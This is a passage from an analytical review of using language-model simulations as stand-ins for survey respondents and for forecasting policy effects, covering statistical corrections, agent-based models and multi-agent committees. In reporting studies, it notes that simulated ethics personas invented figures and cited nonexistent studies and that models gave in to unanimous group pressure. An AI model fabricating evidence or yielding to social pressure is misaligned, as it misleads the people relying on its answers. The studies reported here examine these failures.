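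Elections allow a cleaner test, since nobody can train a model on a result that doesn't exist yet. Verasight finalized its synthetic Senate forecasts five weeks before the vote and picked 9 of 14 winners, compared with 10 for polling averages from the same day. The forecasts leaned 5.7 points too Republican and the polls 3.8. With those leans subtracted, the forecasts typically missed by about 6.0 points and the polls by about 5.1, so the forecasts captured the differences between states almost as well as the polls did. However, the forecasts started from a population that Verasight had calibrated to the 2024 election results, which must have supplied much of the information about those differences.

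Newer models may account for some of the gap between the two studies of twins. Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none that did better overall. But Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than all of these, and their twins agreed with their own humans on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. Park and several colleagues founded or own shares in companies that sell simulations, including Simile, though the data were collected before the companies were founded. The Columbia data are public, so anyone could run Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes to see how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the easier questions.

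## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

If researchers know how far a simulation's answers are from people's, they can subtract the difference. Measuring it requires asking some people the same question, so the simulation is useful only if it adds information beyond their answers.

### Why more simulated people don't help

The expected squared error of an average over N simulated respondents has two parts:

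expected squared error = bias² + variance of the simulated answers / N

The bias is the gap between the real average and the average the simulation would approach as the number of simulated answers, N, grows. Increasing N reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

Suppose a health ministry simulates 10,000 people, and 62% of them support giving younger patients priority for transplants. The standard error is only about half a percentage point, but if real support is 53%, the estimate is nine points too high. Simulating a million people would cut the standard error to about a twentieth of a point without reducing the nine-point error. This is why Verasight's estimates hardly improved when the company used ten times as many agents.

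A larger simulation can also make a wrong answer look certain. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example where the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%. The confidence interval includes the true share when there are only a few simulated answers, but is too narrow to include it when there are about 18 or more.

### Prediction-powered inference

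Now suppose the ministry interviews 400 randomly chosen people and simulates each of them as well. Of the people, 51% support the rule, and of their simulations, 60%. Prediction-powered inference uses this difference to correct the large simulation:

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human − simulated) among the people interviewed

which gives 62% + (51% − 60%) = 53%.

The same sum can be written as 51% + (62% − 60%). The level of support comes from the interviews, and the simulation only adjusts for the 400 people being slightly unrepresentative. In the simulation, the 400 are two points less favourable than the public as a whole, so the estimate goes up by two points. The model can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the same bias is in both the 62% and the 60%, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

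*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, but survey statisticians have long known the formula as the difference estimator. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) introduced it to social science experiments. In this design, human participants are the gold standard, and the model's predictions are extra observations that may or may not be informative.

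The correction also works for treatment effects. Suppose a leaflet raises support by 4 points among the human participants, by 20 points in simulations of those same participants, and by 21 points in a much larger simulation. The corrected effect is 4 + (21 − 20) = 5 points. Simulated effects are often several times too large, but the exaggeration cancels out if it is the same in both simulations. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for such experiments.

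### What the correction buys

Removing the bias is no achievement by itself, since the 400 interviews alone were already unbiased. The simulation has to make the estimate more precise. Let r be the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers, and k the ratio of simulated to human spread. With a very large simulated sample, the variance of the corrected estimate, relative to that of the interviews alone, is

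1 + k² − 2kr

If r is low, this is greater than 1, and the correction adds more noise than it removes. Researchers can avoid this by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (average of all simulated answers − average simulated answer of the people interviewed)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight is r / k, and it reduces the relative variance to 1 − r². Dividing the number of interviews by the relative variance gives the effective sample size, which is how many interviews would be equally precise without a simulation. For 400 interviews and a simulated spread of 0.6 times the human one:

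| Correlation | Weight | Change in variance | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Full | +12% | 357 |
| 0.2 | Best | −4% | 417 |
| 0.8 | Full | −60% | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | Best | −64% | 1,111 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At that level, 384 interviews combined with a simulation give an estimate as precise as 400 interviews alone. If an interview costs $5, the simulation saves $80 on interviews.

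The ministry's corrected estimate of 53% now looks doubtful. Simulated and human yes/no answers with these averages have almost equal spreads, so with a correlation of 0.2, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the interviews alone. The ministry would have done better to ignore the simulation. The best weight for the simulated answers is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 51.4%.

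### Tests on real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three questions: how many calories people had eaten, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They used four small or older models and 100 human answers per question. Without correction, their four simulation methods missed the true average by 35–86%. With a correction and a weight chosen from the data, the error fell to 3–5%.

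Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. The weights chosen for the simulations averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages. Compared with the 100 interviews alone, which is the fairer comparison, adding the simulations increased the effective sample size by only 1 to 7% on average. The largest gain was 14%, for calories, with personas based on people's earlier answers. Giving the simulations full weight reduced the effective sample size from 100 to between 57 and 68.

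In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) ran a much larger test, with 83 questions from two American surveys. They predicted answers for more than three million census records from traits such as age, education and income. The best language-model predictions raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for opinion questions and 2.6% for health questions. For the General Social Survey, with 3,544 respondents, that is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. Conventional statistical programs trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% for opinion questions and 12.2% for health questions. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of how answers vary with age, sex, education or race.

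Conventional prediction programs learn from past answers, and a new question has none. On self-rated health, GPT-5 mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, about the same as those of a conventional program trained on 1,000 people. With the best weight on the predictions, a correlation of 0.44 would improve the precision of an estimate as much as interviewing 24% more people. But opinions about a new transplant rule are probably harder to predict than health, which is unusually easy to predict from age and income.

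Choosing the weight has a cost too, because researchers have to estimate it from the same scarce interviews. Mani and colleagues worked out when this does more harm than good. For answers that follow a bell curve, the correction improves on n interviews only if

r > 1 / √(n − 2)

With a correlation of 0.2, that takes more than 27 interviews, and with 0.1, more than 102. Using the same interviews to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. The usual solution is to split the interviews in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. With a correlation of 0.2, this raises the threshold from 27 interviews to 54.

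The correction stops doing harm at these points, but a useful estimate may take many more interviews. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum because the number depends on the response rate, how much people's answers vary and which group the researcher cares about, among other things.

### When the correction fails

The people interviewed must be a random sample of the population the ministry wants to study, or the researchers must weight them to match it. If people who distrust hospitals hang up on the interviewer, the human average will be wrong, and the corrected estimate will have the same error. Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not correct for such nonresponse. The large set of personas must also represent this population, with traits recorded in the same way.

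The two simulations also have to be identical except for the people simulated. If the developer updates the model after the ministry has simulated its 400 interviewees, the new version might put the 10,000 at 65% instead of 62%. The corrected estimate would then rise from 53% to 56% even though nobody had changed their mind. The question's wording has to stay the same for the same reason. If researchers train the model on some of the interviews, they need other interviews for the correction, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for the correction.

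A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for part of it. In the calorie study, shifting everyone's simulated answer by the same amount reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

It is riskier still to carry a correction from one question to another. The ministry's simulation was nine points too favourable to the transplant rule. If it is five points too unfavourable to a new rule on organ donation, subtracting nine points makes it 14 points too low. Suppose errors on two questions are typically the same size, and correlate at ρ. Correcting one question with the error from the other multiplies the expected squared error by

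2(1 − ρ)

This is 0.4 when ρ is 0.8 and 1.6 when ρ is 0.2, so the borrowed correction helps only if the errors correlate at more than 0.5. A researcher with no human answers to the second question can't check whether they do. *Validating language models as study participants* argues that success on some tasks isn't sufficient evidence that a model will succeed on related ones.

A model's errors on the same question are similar enough across groups for a correction to carry over. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared models' errors for the whole American public with their errors for groups such as women or younger voters, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.89. They then estimated each group's answer by adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the nation to the real national result. For Claude Fable 5.2, this made the group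 estimates as accurate as interviewing 116 members of the group, up from 27 without the national result.

### How many people a model is worth

Bang and colleagues define a model's worth as the size of the random sample of people that would have the same average squared error. On a question that splits the public 60/40, a sample of 100 people is typically off by 4.9 points. A sample of 23 is typically off by about 10, so a model with that typical error on such questions is worth about 23 people.

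Sixteen models estimated the share of people choosing each option. On 961 questions from older surveys, their estimates were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 the most accurate. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. Combining all 16 models on the older surveys was only as accurate as a sample of 25 people, barely better than the best model alone, because the models make largely the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

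Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on opinion questions. This doesn't show that GPT-4o, a much older model, is better than Claude Fable 5.2, because they measured the average score on each question rather than the share choosing each option, and defined worth differently. On school mathematics questions, none of their eight models was worth much more than 20 students.

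If a model is worth w people, researchers can treat its estimate as w extra respondents:

estimate = (n × human average + w × model's estimate) / (n + w)

On average, the result is as accurate as n + w interviews. In tests on surveys that Bang and colleagues had not used to set the weights, 20 interviews combined with simulated answers were as accurate as 43 interviews alone, and 100 were as accurate as 123. With a correlation of 0.2, prediction-powered inference would add the equivalent of less than one interview to a sample of 20, even with the best weight, and would need a sample of about 550 to add the equivalent of 23.

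Pooling is much better for small samples because it accepts some bias. If the ministry had only 20 interviews, a model worth 23 people would get more than half the weight, and nine points of bias in the model would become nearly five in the estimate. This is still better than relying on the 20 interviews alone, which are typically off by 11 points. But the figure of 23 people is based on the model's record on other questions, and for the best model, the worst tenth of questions caused half of the squared error. Prediction-powered inference removes the bias on the question at hand, while pooling is accurate only on average across questions. I expect a pollster with hundreds of questions to prefer pooling, but a ministry with one important question has good reason to pay for more interviews.

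Older human data can be worth far more than any model. For 44 questions that a weekly poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 improved when the prompt included real results from the same survey. On one set of weekly polls, it was worth 31 respondents with no real results, 38 with results from three other questions, and 50 with results from half the survey.

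### Choosing the settings that give the desired result

Anyone running a simulation has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and the personal details to include. Many combinations are defensible, so a researcher can try several and report the one with the most convenient result. Statisticians call this freedom analytic flexibility.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much the choice of settings changes simulated results. Among 85 people who had answered questions about racial preference and about whether people get what they deserve, the two measures correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 combinations of settings, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5, one combination gave 0.24, close to the human figure, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.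 Randomness in the output can't explain most of the range, because the range was just as wide among the combinations with a temperature of zero.

Published findings depend on the settings too. In one part of *Out of One, Many*, GPT-3 predicted each person's answer to one question from their other answers, and the pattern of associations between answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. Cummins repeated this with 66 other combinations of settings, using newer models and 500 of the original respondents. Among the 53 combinations that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the settings, a researcher could have used the same data to argue that silicon sampling works well or that it hardly works.

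If researchers fix the settings in advance and correct the results with human answers, a bad choice of settings makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Trying many settings and picking a favourite corrected estimate does bias it. In the ministry's case, other settings might put the 10,000 four points below the simulated interviewees instead of two points above them. With full weight, the estimate would then be 47% instead of 53%, turning a majority into a minority. With a weight of 0.2, the two estimates would be 50.2% and 51.4%, so a small weight leaves much less room for manipulation.

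Cummins proposes that researchers preregister what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, what counts as success and, where possible, the settings they will try. They should report the results for every setting they try. To pick the best setting, they should use one part of the human data and then test that setting on the rest.

Choosing the best settings takes a lot of human data. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the settings that worked best on one half reproduced the human correlation to within 0.003, but on the other half they were off by 0.381. Much of this was noise in the human data, since the human correlation was 0.17 in one half and 0.36 in the other. With the 500 respondents, the best settings held up well, scoring 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. Researchers who need hundreds of human answers to choose their settings should ask,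 as Cummins does, whether to put that effort into interviewing people instead.

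## Running a policy through simulated agents

A corrected survey estimate can show how many of a city's residents support a housing policy, but not what would happen if the city adopted it. To forecast the effects, researchers give a language model one of three roles. The model can act as the policymaker and choose among policies. It can stand in for the affected population and predict how tenants, farmers or commuters would respond. Or it can translate the text of a policy into numbers or rules for a conventional agent-based model, which then runs the simulation.

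A model could be a poor policymaker and still predict tenants' reactions well. Errors in translation are the hardest to notice, because a simulation runs just as smoothly with the wrong rules as with the right ones. The homelessness study by Le Coz and colleagues used language models as both policymaker and translator. The homeless people in its simulation are simple agents that follow a table of numbers, not language models.

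### Choosing a homelessness policy

The researchers first worked with experts to write one dilemma about homelessness in Barcelona. GPT-4.1 then used it as an example to write 40 scenarios each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, plus ten not tied to any city. Each of the 170 scenarios puts a nonprofit in charge and offers four policies, for a total of 680. In one, the nonprofit must recommend whether Barcelona should spend €24 million on prefabricated homes, permanent flats, rent vouchers with job coaching, or a community land trust with gardens.

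Each policy has one or more tags from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be. They include life, bodily health, practical reason (planning one's own life) and affiliation (living with and caring about others). The tags make it possible to compare the kinds of good that different choosers favour.

Six models, from the small Granite 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, picked a top policy and ranked all four. Granite agreed with the others less often, but the rest picked the same policy as one another about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. One expert each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend also ranked the policies in ten local and ten general scenarios. The study reports these comparisons:

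| Comparison | Scenarios | Same top choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Local | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | Local | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | General | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | General | 60% | 0.33 |
| The two experts | General | 40% | 0.07 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert on six of ten scenarios, while the two experts agreed with each other on four of ten. Le Coz and colleagues find this notable, but the difference is only two scenarios. Two people choosing at random would match on at least four scenarios about 22% of the time, so the experts' agreement could be chance. And with only one expert per city, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1's choices differ from the profession's or just from that expert's.

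GPT-4.1 and the experts also favoured different kinds of policy. The experts often prioritised practical reason and affiliation, for example through skills training or peer support, while GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect life and physical health. For an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg, the expert ranked a surge in policing first. GPT-4.1 ranked it last and chose a supervised consumption site, with the justification that it "saves most lives".

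This comparison contains several value judgements. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the scenarios, so its output determined which problems count as typical, and it later chose among policies that it had written itself. No one could choose a policy that it had left out. The tags are also debatable. The policing surge is tagged as protecting bodily integrity because it is supposed to restore public order, but someone who sleeps on that street might consider it a threat to theirs. The expert's choice would then count as evidence of a different priority. The GPT models were also prompted to identify the capabilities each policy restores before ranking it, which steers them towards Nussbaum's framework.

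### Deciding who gets help

Officials have to apply a city's policy to individual cases, and a model could do that job too. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Street-Level AI*, using real questionnaires from people seeking homeless services in St. Louis. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. For each pair of households, the models picked the one that should get more intensive help, and the researchers turned these choices into full rankings.

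When they repeated the procedure with the same model and households, the two rankings correlated at only 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek. Each household took part in well over a hundred comparisons, so even a weak but steady preference should have produced similar rankings. The rankings' correlations with the official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

Current models are far more capable than these two, so we can infer little from the results about what a city could buy today. But anyone who wants to use a newer model this way should run the same check first, since a ranking that changes completely on the second run can't be fair. The official scores are also an imperfect standard. They hardly predicted which families and young people received housing, partly because that also depends on which homes are available.

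### Rewriting the rules of a simulated Barcelona

To test the effects of a policy, Le Coz and colleagues used an existing agent-based model of Barcelona. Each agent has 14 needs, from food and shelter to friendship and status, which become less satisfied over time. Every simulated hour, the agent takes an action that helps with its most pressing needs. A table of 14 needs by 11 actions lists how much each action helps with each need. For a homeless agent, stealing food scores 0.7 for food, and going to a reception centre scores 0.5 for food and 0.7 for shelter.

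DeepSeek-R1 received the text of a policy and this table, with instructions to change the numbers that the policy would affect. The researchers ran the simulation ten times with the original table and ten times with the new one, for two simulated months each. They did this for three Barcelona scenarios in which the expert and GPT-4.1 had preferred different policies. These are the homeless agents' average levels of satisfaction, from 0 to 1, in the scenario about the €24 million:

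| Needs | No policy | GPT-4.1's choice | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.782 |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| Belonging | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.785 |
| Self-esteem | 0.939 | 0.977 | 0.966 |

Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the model's policies seem to strike a better overall balance. The differences were smaller in the other two scenarios, and in one of them the two policies differed by at most 0.003 on every row. The significance tests also compare each policy with no policy rather than with the other policy.

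A bigger problem is that the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 largely determined what results the simulation could produce. The model had to make at least two to four changes, each limited to about 0.03, and identify which needs the policy would improve most. The results therefore can't show that a policy is useless or that it is excellent. By the prompt's arithmetic, a visit to a reception centre restores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of an agent's need for shelter, and the largest permitted change raises this to 0.51. Although the scenario is about housing, the table has no action for living in a home, so a permanent flat can only be represented as a slightly better reception centre or as a small bonus for something else.

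The starting values are also odd. Without any policy, the homeless agents' need for safety, which includes employment and financial security, is 96% satisfied. One reason may be that human modellers, who can make questionable assumptions just as language models can, gave begging and education the same score in the original table for meeting the need for employment.

The choice of outcomes also favours some policies over others. The scenarios use Nussbaum's capabilities, but the simulation uses needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. None of the 14 needs corresponds closely to practical reason, one of the experts' main priorities, so a policy that helps people plan their own lives gets credit only if DeepSeek-R1 records the benefit under another need, such as freedom or status.

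To test how much a policy's content matters, a control could raise three random numbers in the table by the same small amounts. If the agents then did about as well as they did under the real policies, the simulation would be measuring the effect of editing the table rather than of the policy. Several models and a few social workers could also rewrite the table independently. The ten runs measure randomness in the simulation, but apparently not in the translation of the policy into numbers, so nobody knows whether a second attempt by DeepSeek-R1 would have reversed the result.

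### Limiting what the model can change

Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models*, kept the language model under tighter control. They started with an agent-based model of Irish dairy farms in which the probability that a farm installs solar panels depends on the expected profit, U:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αU + β)))

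Earlier work had fixed α and β by calibration. ChatGPT-5.5 then proposed three sets of rules, called conservative, balanced and optimistic, for how strongly farmers also respond to grants, loans, electricity prices and similar conditions. The researchers checked and refined these rules before running anything, and the language model took no part in the simulation itself. The rules combine the conditions into a score B from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and multiply the probability p by

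1 + s × (B − 50) / 50

The sensitivity s is 0.25 in the conservative rules, 0.5 in the balanced ones and 0.7 in the optimistic ones. If conditions score 70, the balanced rules multiply the probability by 1.2, so a farm's 10% chance of installing panels becomes 12%. Upper and lower limits on the multiplier prevent extreme results.

With a 50% grant, the original model predicts 3,293 farms with solar panels by 2040. The conservative rules raise this to 3,448, the balanced rules to 3,498 and the optimistic rules to 3,681. The consistent order, which Faiud and colleagues present as evidence that the method is stable, mainly shows that the simulation applied the rules correctly. Their prompt had asked for modest, moderate and stronger adjustments, and they checked the order before accepting the rules.

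Anyone can read these rules and rerun the model, which answers much of Larooij and Törnberg's complaint that nobody can inspect a language model's reasons. The rules could still be wrong, and as Faiud and colleagues acknowledge, they are not measurements of what farmers do. This matters because an untested assumption about farmers changes the forecast about as much as the policy does. The optimistic rules raise adoption by 11 to 13%, and moving from the policy with a 40% grant to the one with a 60% grant raises it by 12%.

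A simulation can also use a language model to assess the agents and fixed formulas to set the policy. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) simulated 30 residents of a care home for 200 days. Every week, a small Llama model assessed the loneliest residents, and formulas used its ratings to adjust social events and home visits. Average loneliness ended at 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.687 when the language model set the policy directly, 0.674 with a fixed policy and 0.717 with no policy.

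The results may simply reflect more visits to more residents, though the researchers credit the separation of diagnosis from control. In every run, the formulas raised the chance of a visit from 30% to the maximum of 50% and expanded eligibility to its limit. Visits have no cost in this simulation, so a fixed policy with the maximum number of visits from the first day would probably have worked at least as well without any language model. The only fixed policy they tested stayed at the lower starting level. The formulas do let an official see exactly why the number of visits went up.

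### Predicting how people would respond

Predicting a population's response requires knowing what makes people act. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) argues that demographic labels leave out the practical obstacles. Two tenants might equally like the idea of an energy-saving renovation, but one may have no time to read the plans or may fear a higher rent. The paper's personas therefore describe how a tenant sees the costs and benefits of renovation, with types such as "Financially Alarmed" and "Personal Comfort Seekers".

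They tested the personas on survey answers from 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands, mostly in social housing. On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 missed the real answer by an average of 1.48 points without the personas and 1.09 with them. The average error fell to 1.03 when the prompt also asked the model to consider burdens, uncertainty and gains before answering. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, missed by 0.87. No model matched more than 37% of answers exactly.

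The improvement looks much less impressive next to a program that always gives the neutral answer, 3. In the study, 36% of the answers were a 3, so this program would be exactly right that often and miss by about 0.91 points on average. That is better than any version of GPT-3.5 and nearly as good as the best fine-tuned model. The models did worst on answers of 1 and 5, which come from the tenants whose reactions a housing association most needs to anticipate.

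The personas may also have contained some of the answers. They come from an earlier analysis of what tenants saw as the benefits and barriers of renovation, and the models had to predict answers on the same subject. Xia and colleagues describe a program that infers a tenant's type from traits such as age, but they also write that each type reflects the tenant's "observed survey pattern". If the types do reflect survey answers, part of the improvement comes from telling the model what the tenant had already answered. The study also doesn't test behaviour, because the tenants rated what they cared about but didn't have to accept or refuse a renovation.

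The digital twins that Koaik and colleagues built for Covid-19 rules in the United Arab Emirates do predict behaviour. Each of the ten personas receives the date and an index from 0 to 100 of how strict the rules are. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, then gives the probability that this person goes to work, visits a park and so on. The researchers average the ten answers and convert them into a change in the number of visits:

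predicted change = α × average probability + β

They chose α and β separately for each category to fit the first year of data, and tested the result on ten later dates. The average error is 25.8, but it rises to 78.3 without this conversion. Keeping the conversion but using only one persona gives an error of 32.2, about the same as the statistical baseline's 32.5.

The fitted line corrects any steady exaggeration, so the simulated probabilities only have to rise and fall with the real numbers. The strictness index in the prompt already tracks those numbers to some extent, so fitting the same line to the index alone would show what the personas add. The model also had the benefit of hindsight, since the prompt gave the date and its training data presumably include a great deal about the pandemic.

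Koaik and colleagues also predicted what share of people would have stayed at home on 15 April 2020 under other rules. The share was 73% at a strictness of 60, 93% at the actual level of 90, and 95% at 100. They reasonably consider this a check of plausibility rather than proof of cause and effect. A government planning a new policy, such as a congestion charge, would not have a year of data on behaviour under that policy to estimate α and β.

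### Predicting who gains and who loses

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated stakeholders with simpler methods on the same policies. Its dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. A model receives the text of a policy and information meant to predate the decision. It predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each affected group will benefit or suffer.

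The researchers tested three methods of predicting whether 153 policies would benefit or harm stakeholders of 34 types, such as chipmakers. In the first, one prompt asked about all the stakeholders together. In the second, a separate agent played each stakeholder, and in the third, those agents also read one another's answers and revised their own once. The researchers scored the predictions with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to benefit and harm. The single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate agents with all three language models, and letting the agents revise their answers changed the score by at most 0.02. The single prompt probably did better because it lets the model compare all the groups.

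Adding detailed profiles of the stakeholders' activities and interests could even lower a model's score, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen examples of earlier policies with the correct answers raised the score in eight of nine settings. In a separate test with 12 broader groups, a small Qwen model trained on such examples scored 0.85, at least 0.17 higher than much larger models that relied on prompts alone.

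For the 34 stakeholder types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the "correct" answers from the expert analyses. These answers are judgements, so a high score means agreement with the analysts, who may have been wrong about who would benefit. Whether a bill passed is a matter of record, but the models struggled to predict it better than a very simple rule. Knowing only whether a bill was before the US Congress gave a balanced accuracy of 86%. A model that read the bill reached 80%, and information about earlier events raised this to 89%. However, when the researchers checked the events for 50 policies, many came from analyses published after the date of the bill, so the model may have had some hindsight here too.

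### What interaction adds

Interaction is the main reason to build an agent-based model, and it produced the segregation in Schelling's model. PolicyCast suggests that conversation between language models doesn't automatically add as much. When Qwen agents exchanged messages about 20 policies for 20 rounds, their prediction scores got worse by 0.04 to 0.09. Formal debate left the scores unchanged, mostly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers.

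Conversation can still change what agents do, though apparently not by persuading them. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which one agent had accepted a proposal from another. They restarted the receiving agent from the same point with different prompts and checked whether it took the proposed action:

| What the agent received | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full argument | 35.5% |
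| Only a mention that the action was possible | 40.5% |

The gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the argument clearly did no better than a bare mention. Anyone who reads the transcript of such a simulation will see a persuasive pitch followed by agreement, and will naturally assume that the pitch caused the agreement.

The same question arises for a simulated panel on ventilators from the Uehiro Oxford Institute. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had OpenAI's o3 play six members of a committee with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. The members made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four rules. They disagreed mainly about whether doctors may take a ventilator from a patient who is doing badly and give it to someone with better chances.

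In the first debate, a nurse and a consequentialist (who judges a rule by its results) voted to allow this. The other four members were a disability-rights advocate, a virtue ethicist, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. They preferred to rank patients by prognosis, settle ties with a weighted lottery and never take a ventilator away for someone else's benefit. For the second debate, Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a legal adviser and a Kantian, who reasons from universal duties. The lottery plan again won by four votes to two, but with different supporters. The nurse and the consequentialist now voted for it, while the virtue ethicist joined the Kantian in supporting a rule without a lottery.

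Three of the four members who took part in both debates changed their votes. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post by Zohny, links the nurse's change to the legal adviser, who had argued that reallocating ventilators could be unlawful. That is plausible, but Zohny replaced two members at once and ran each debate only once. The model's output was also partly random, so some votes might have changed even with the same six members. Repeating each debate twenty times would show how stable the votes are. Another version could keep the original panel and add one sentence about the legal risk to the case description. If the nurse still changed sides, that would suggest the information mattered rather than the lawyer's presence, as in PolicyCast.

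The transcripts are useful, as Zohny recommends, for finding arguments that a real committee might overlook. They are much weaker evidence about which rule is best, because a model can evidently produce a calculation for whichever side it ends up on. In the first debate, the consequentialist persona calculated that reallocation would save six to nine more people. In the second, it put the gain from public trust, fewer lawsuits and better staff retention at about 75 years of healthy life, which outweighed the lives lost. Zohny reports that the personas sometimes made up figures of this kind or cited studies that don't exist.

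### Moral judgement in groups of models

Discussion in groups can also shift models' moral judgments in a consistent direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model, which discussed each case for six rounds. When a dilemma required directly harming one person to help more people, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times those of a model alone. Ratings did not clearly shift when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

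Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which people in groups became more sensitive to an action's consequences. The models seemed to shift because they gave less weight to moral rules in some cases and treated strangers and familiar people more impartially in others. A simulated committee could therefore match a human one on these dilemmas but respond differently when the number of lives at stake changes.

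It is also unclear how much of the shift requires a group. The agents in each group were copies of one model, and the discussion gave them more text and more chances to reconsider. A good comparison would be a single model that reviewed its own answer six times. If its ratings moved just as far, longer deliberation would explain the shift.

How opinions are split within a group also affects how a simulated agent responds. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) put a model in a discussion with three copies of itself and varied how many opposed its initial view. The more capable of the seven models tested, which included GPT-5.4, resisted a majority but gave in when all three copies opposed them. One model became more confident when a single ally broke the consensus. People behave similarly in classic conformity experiments, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a committee.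 But it also means that adding or removing one dissenter can decide the result.

Group labels can also affect how agents respond. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the majority belonged to their own group, and less likely when it belonged to another group. A researcher who labels simulated citizens by party or region may therefore unintentionally add conformity and polarisation. Only a comparison with real groups could show whether the amount is realistic.

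### Simulated crises

Military crises were an early subject for these simulations. In 2023, Hua and colleagues used language-model agents to simulate world wars, and in 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied the risk of escalation in military and diplomatic decisions. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so we can't infer from their results how a current model would act in a crisis.

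The newer work on PolicyCast includes a milder international conflict, the American export controls on semiconductors in 2022. No agent changed its official position in three simulated negotiations of ten rounds each, although the written summaries described movement. With the default instructions, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told the agents to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

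Both results are reasons to be cautious about crisis simulations. If mentioning an action makes an agent several times more likely to take it, a list of options that includes a missile strike could produce strikes that the agents would not otherwise have proposed. Researchers can test for this by running the same crisis with different lists, including one with more ways to back down. If the agents stop escalating when the list changes, their earlier escalation would be a poor guide to what a government, or a model advising one, would do.

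## Validating a policy forecast and deciding what it may be used for

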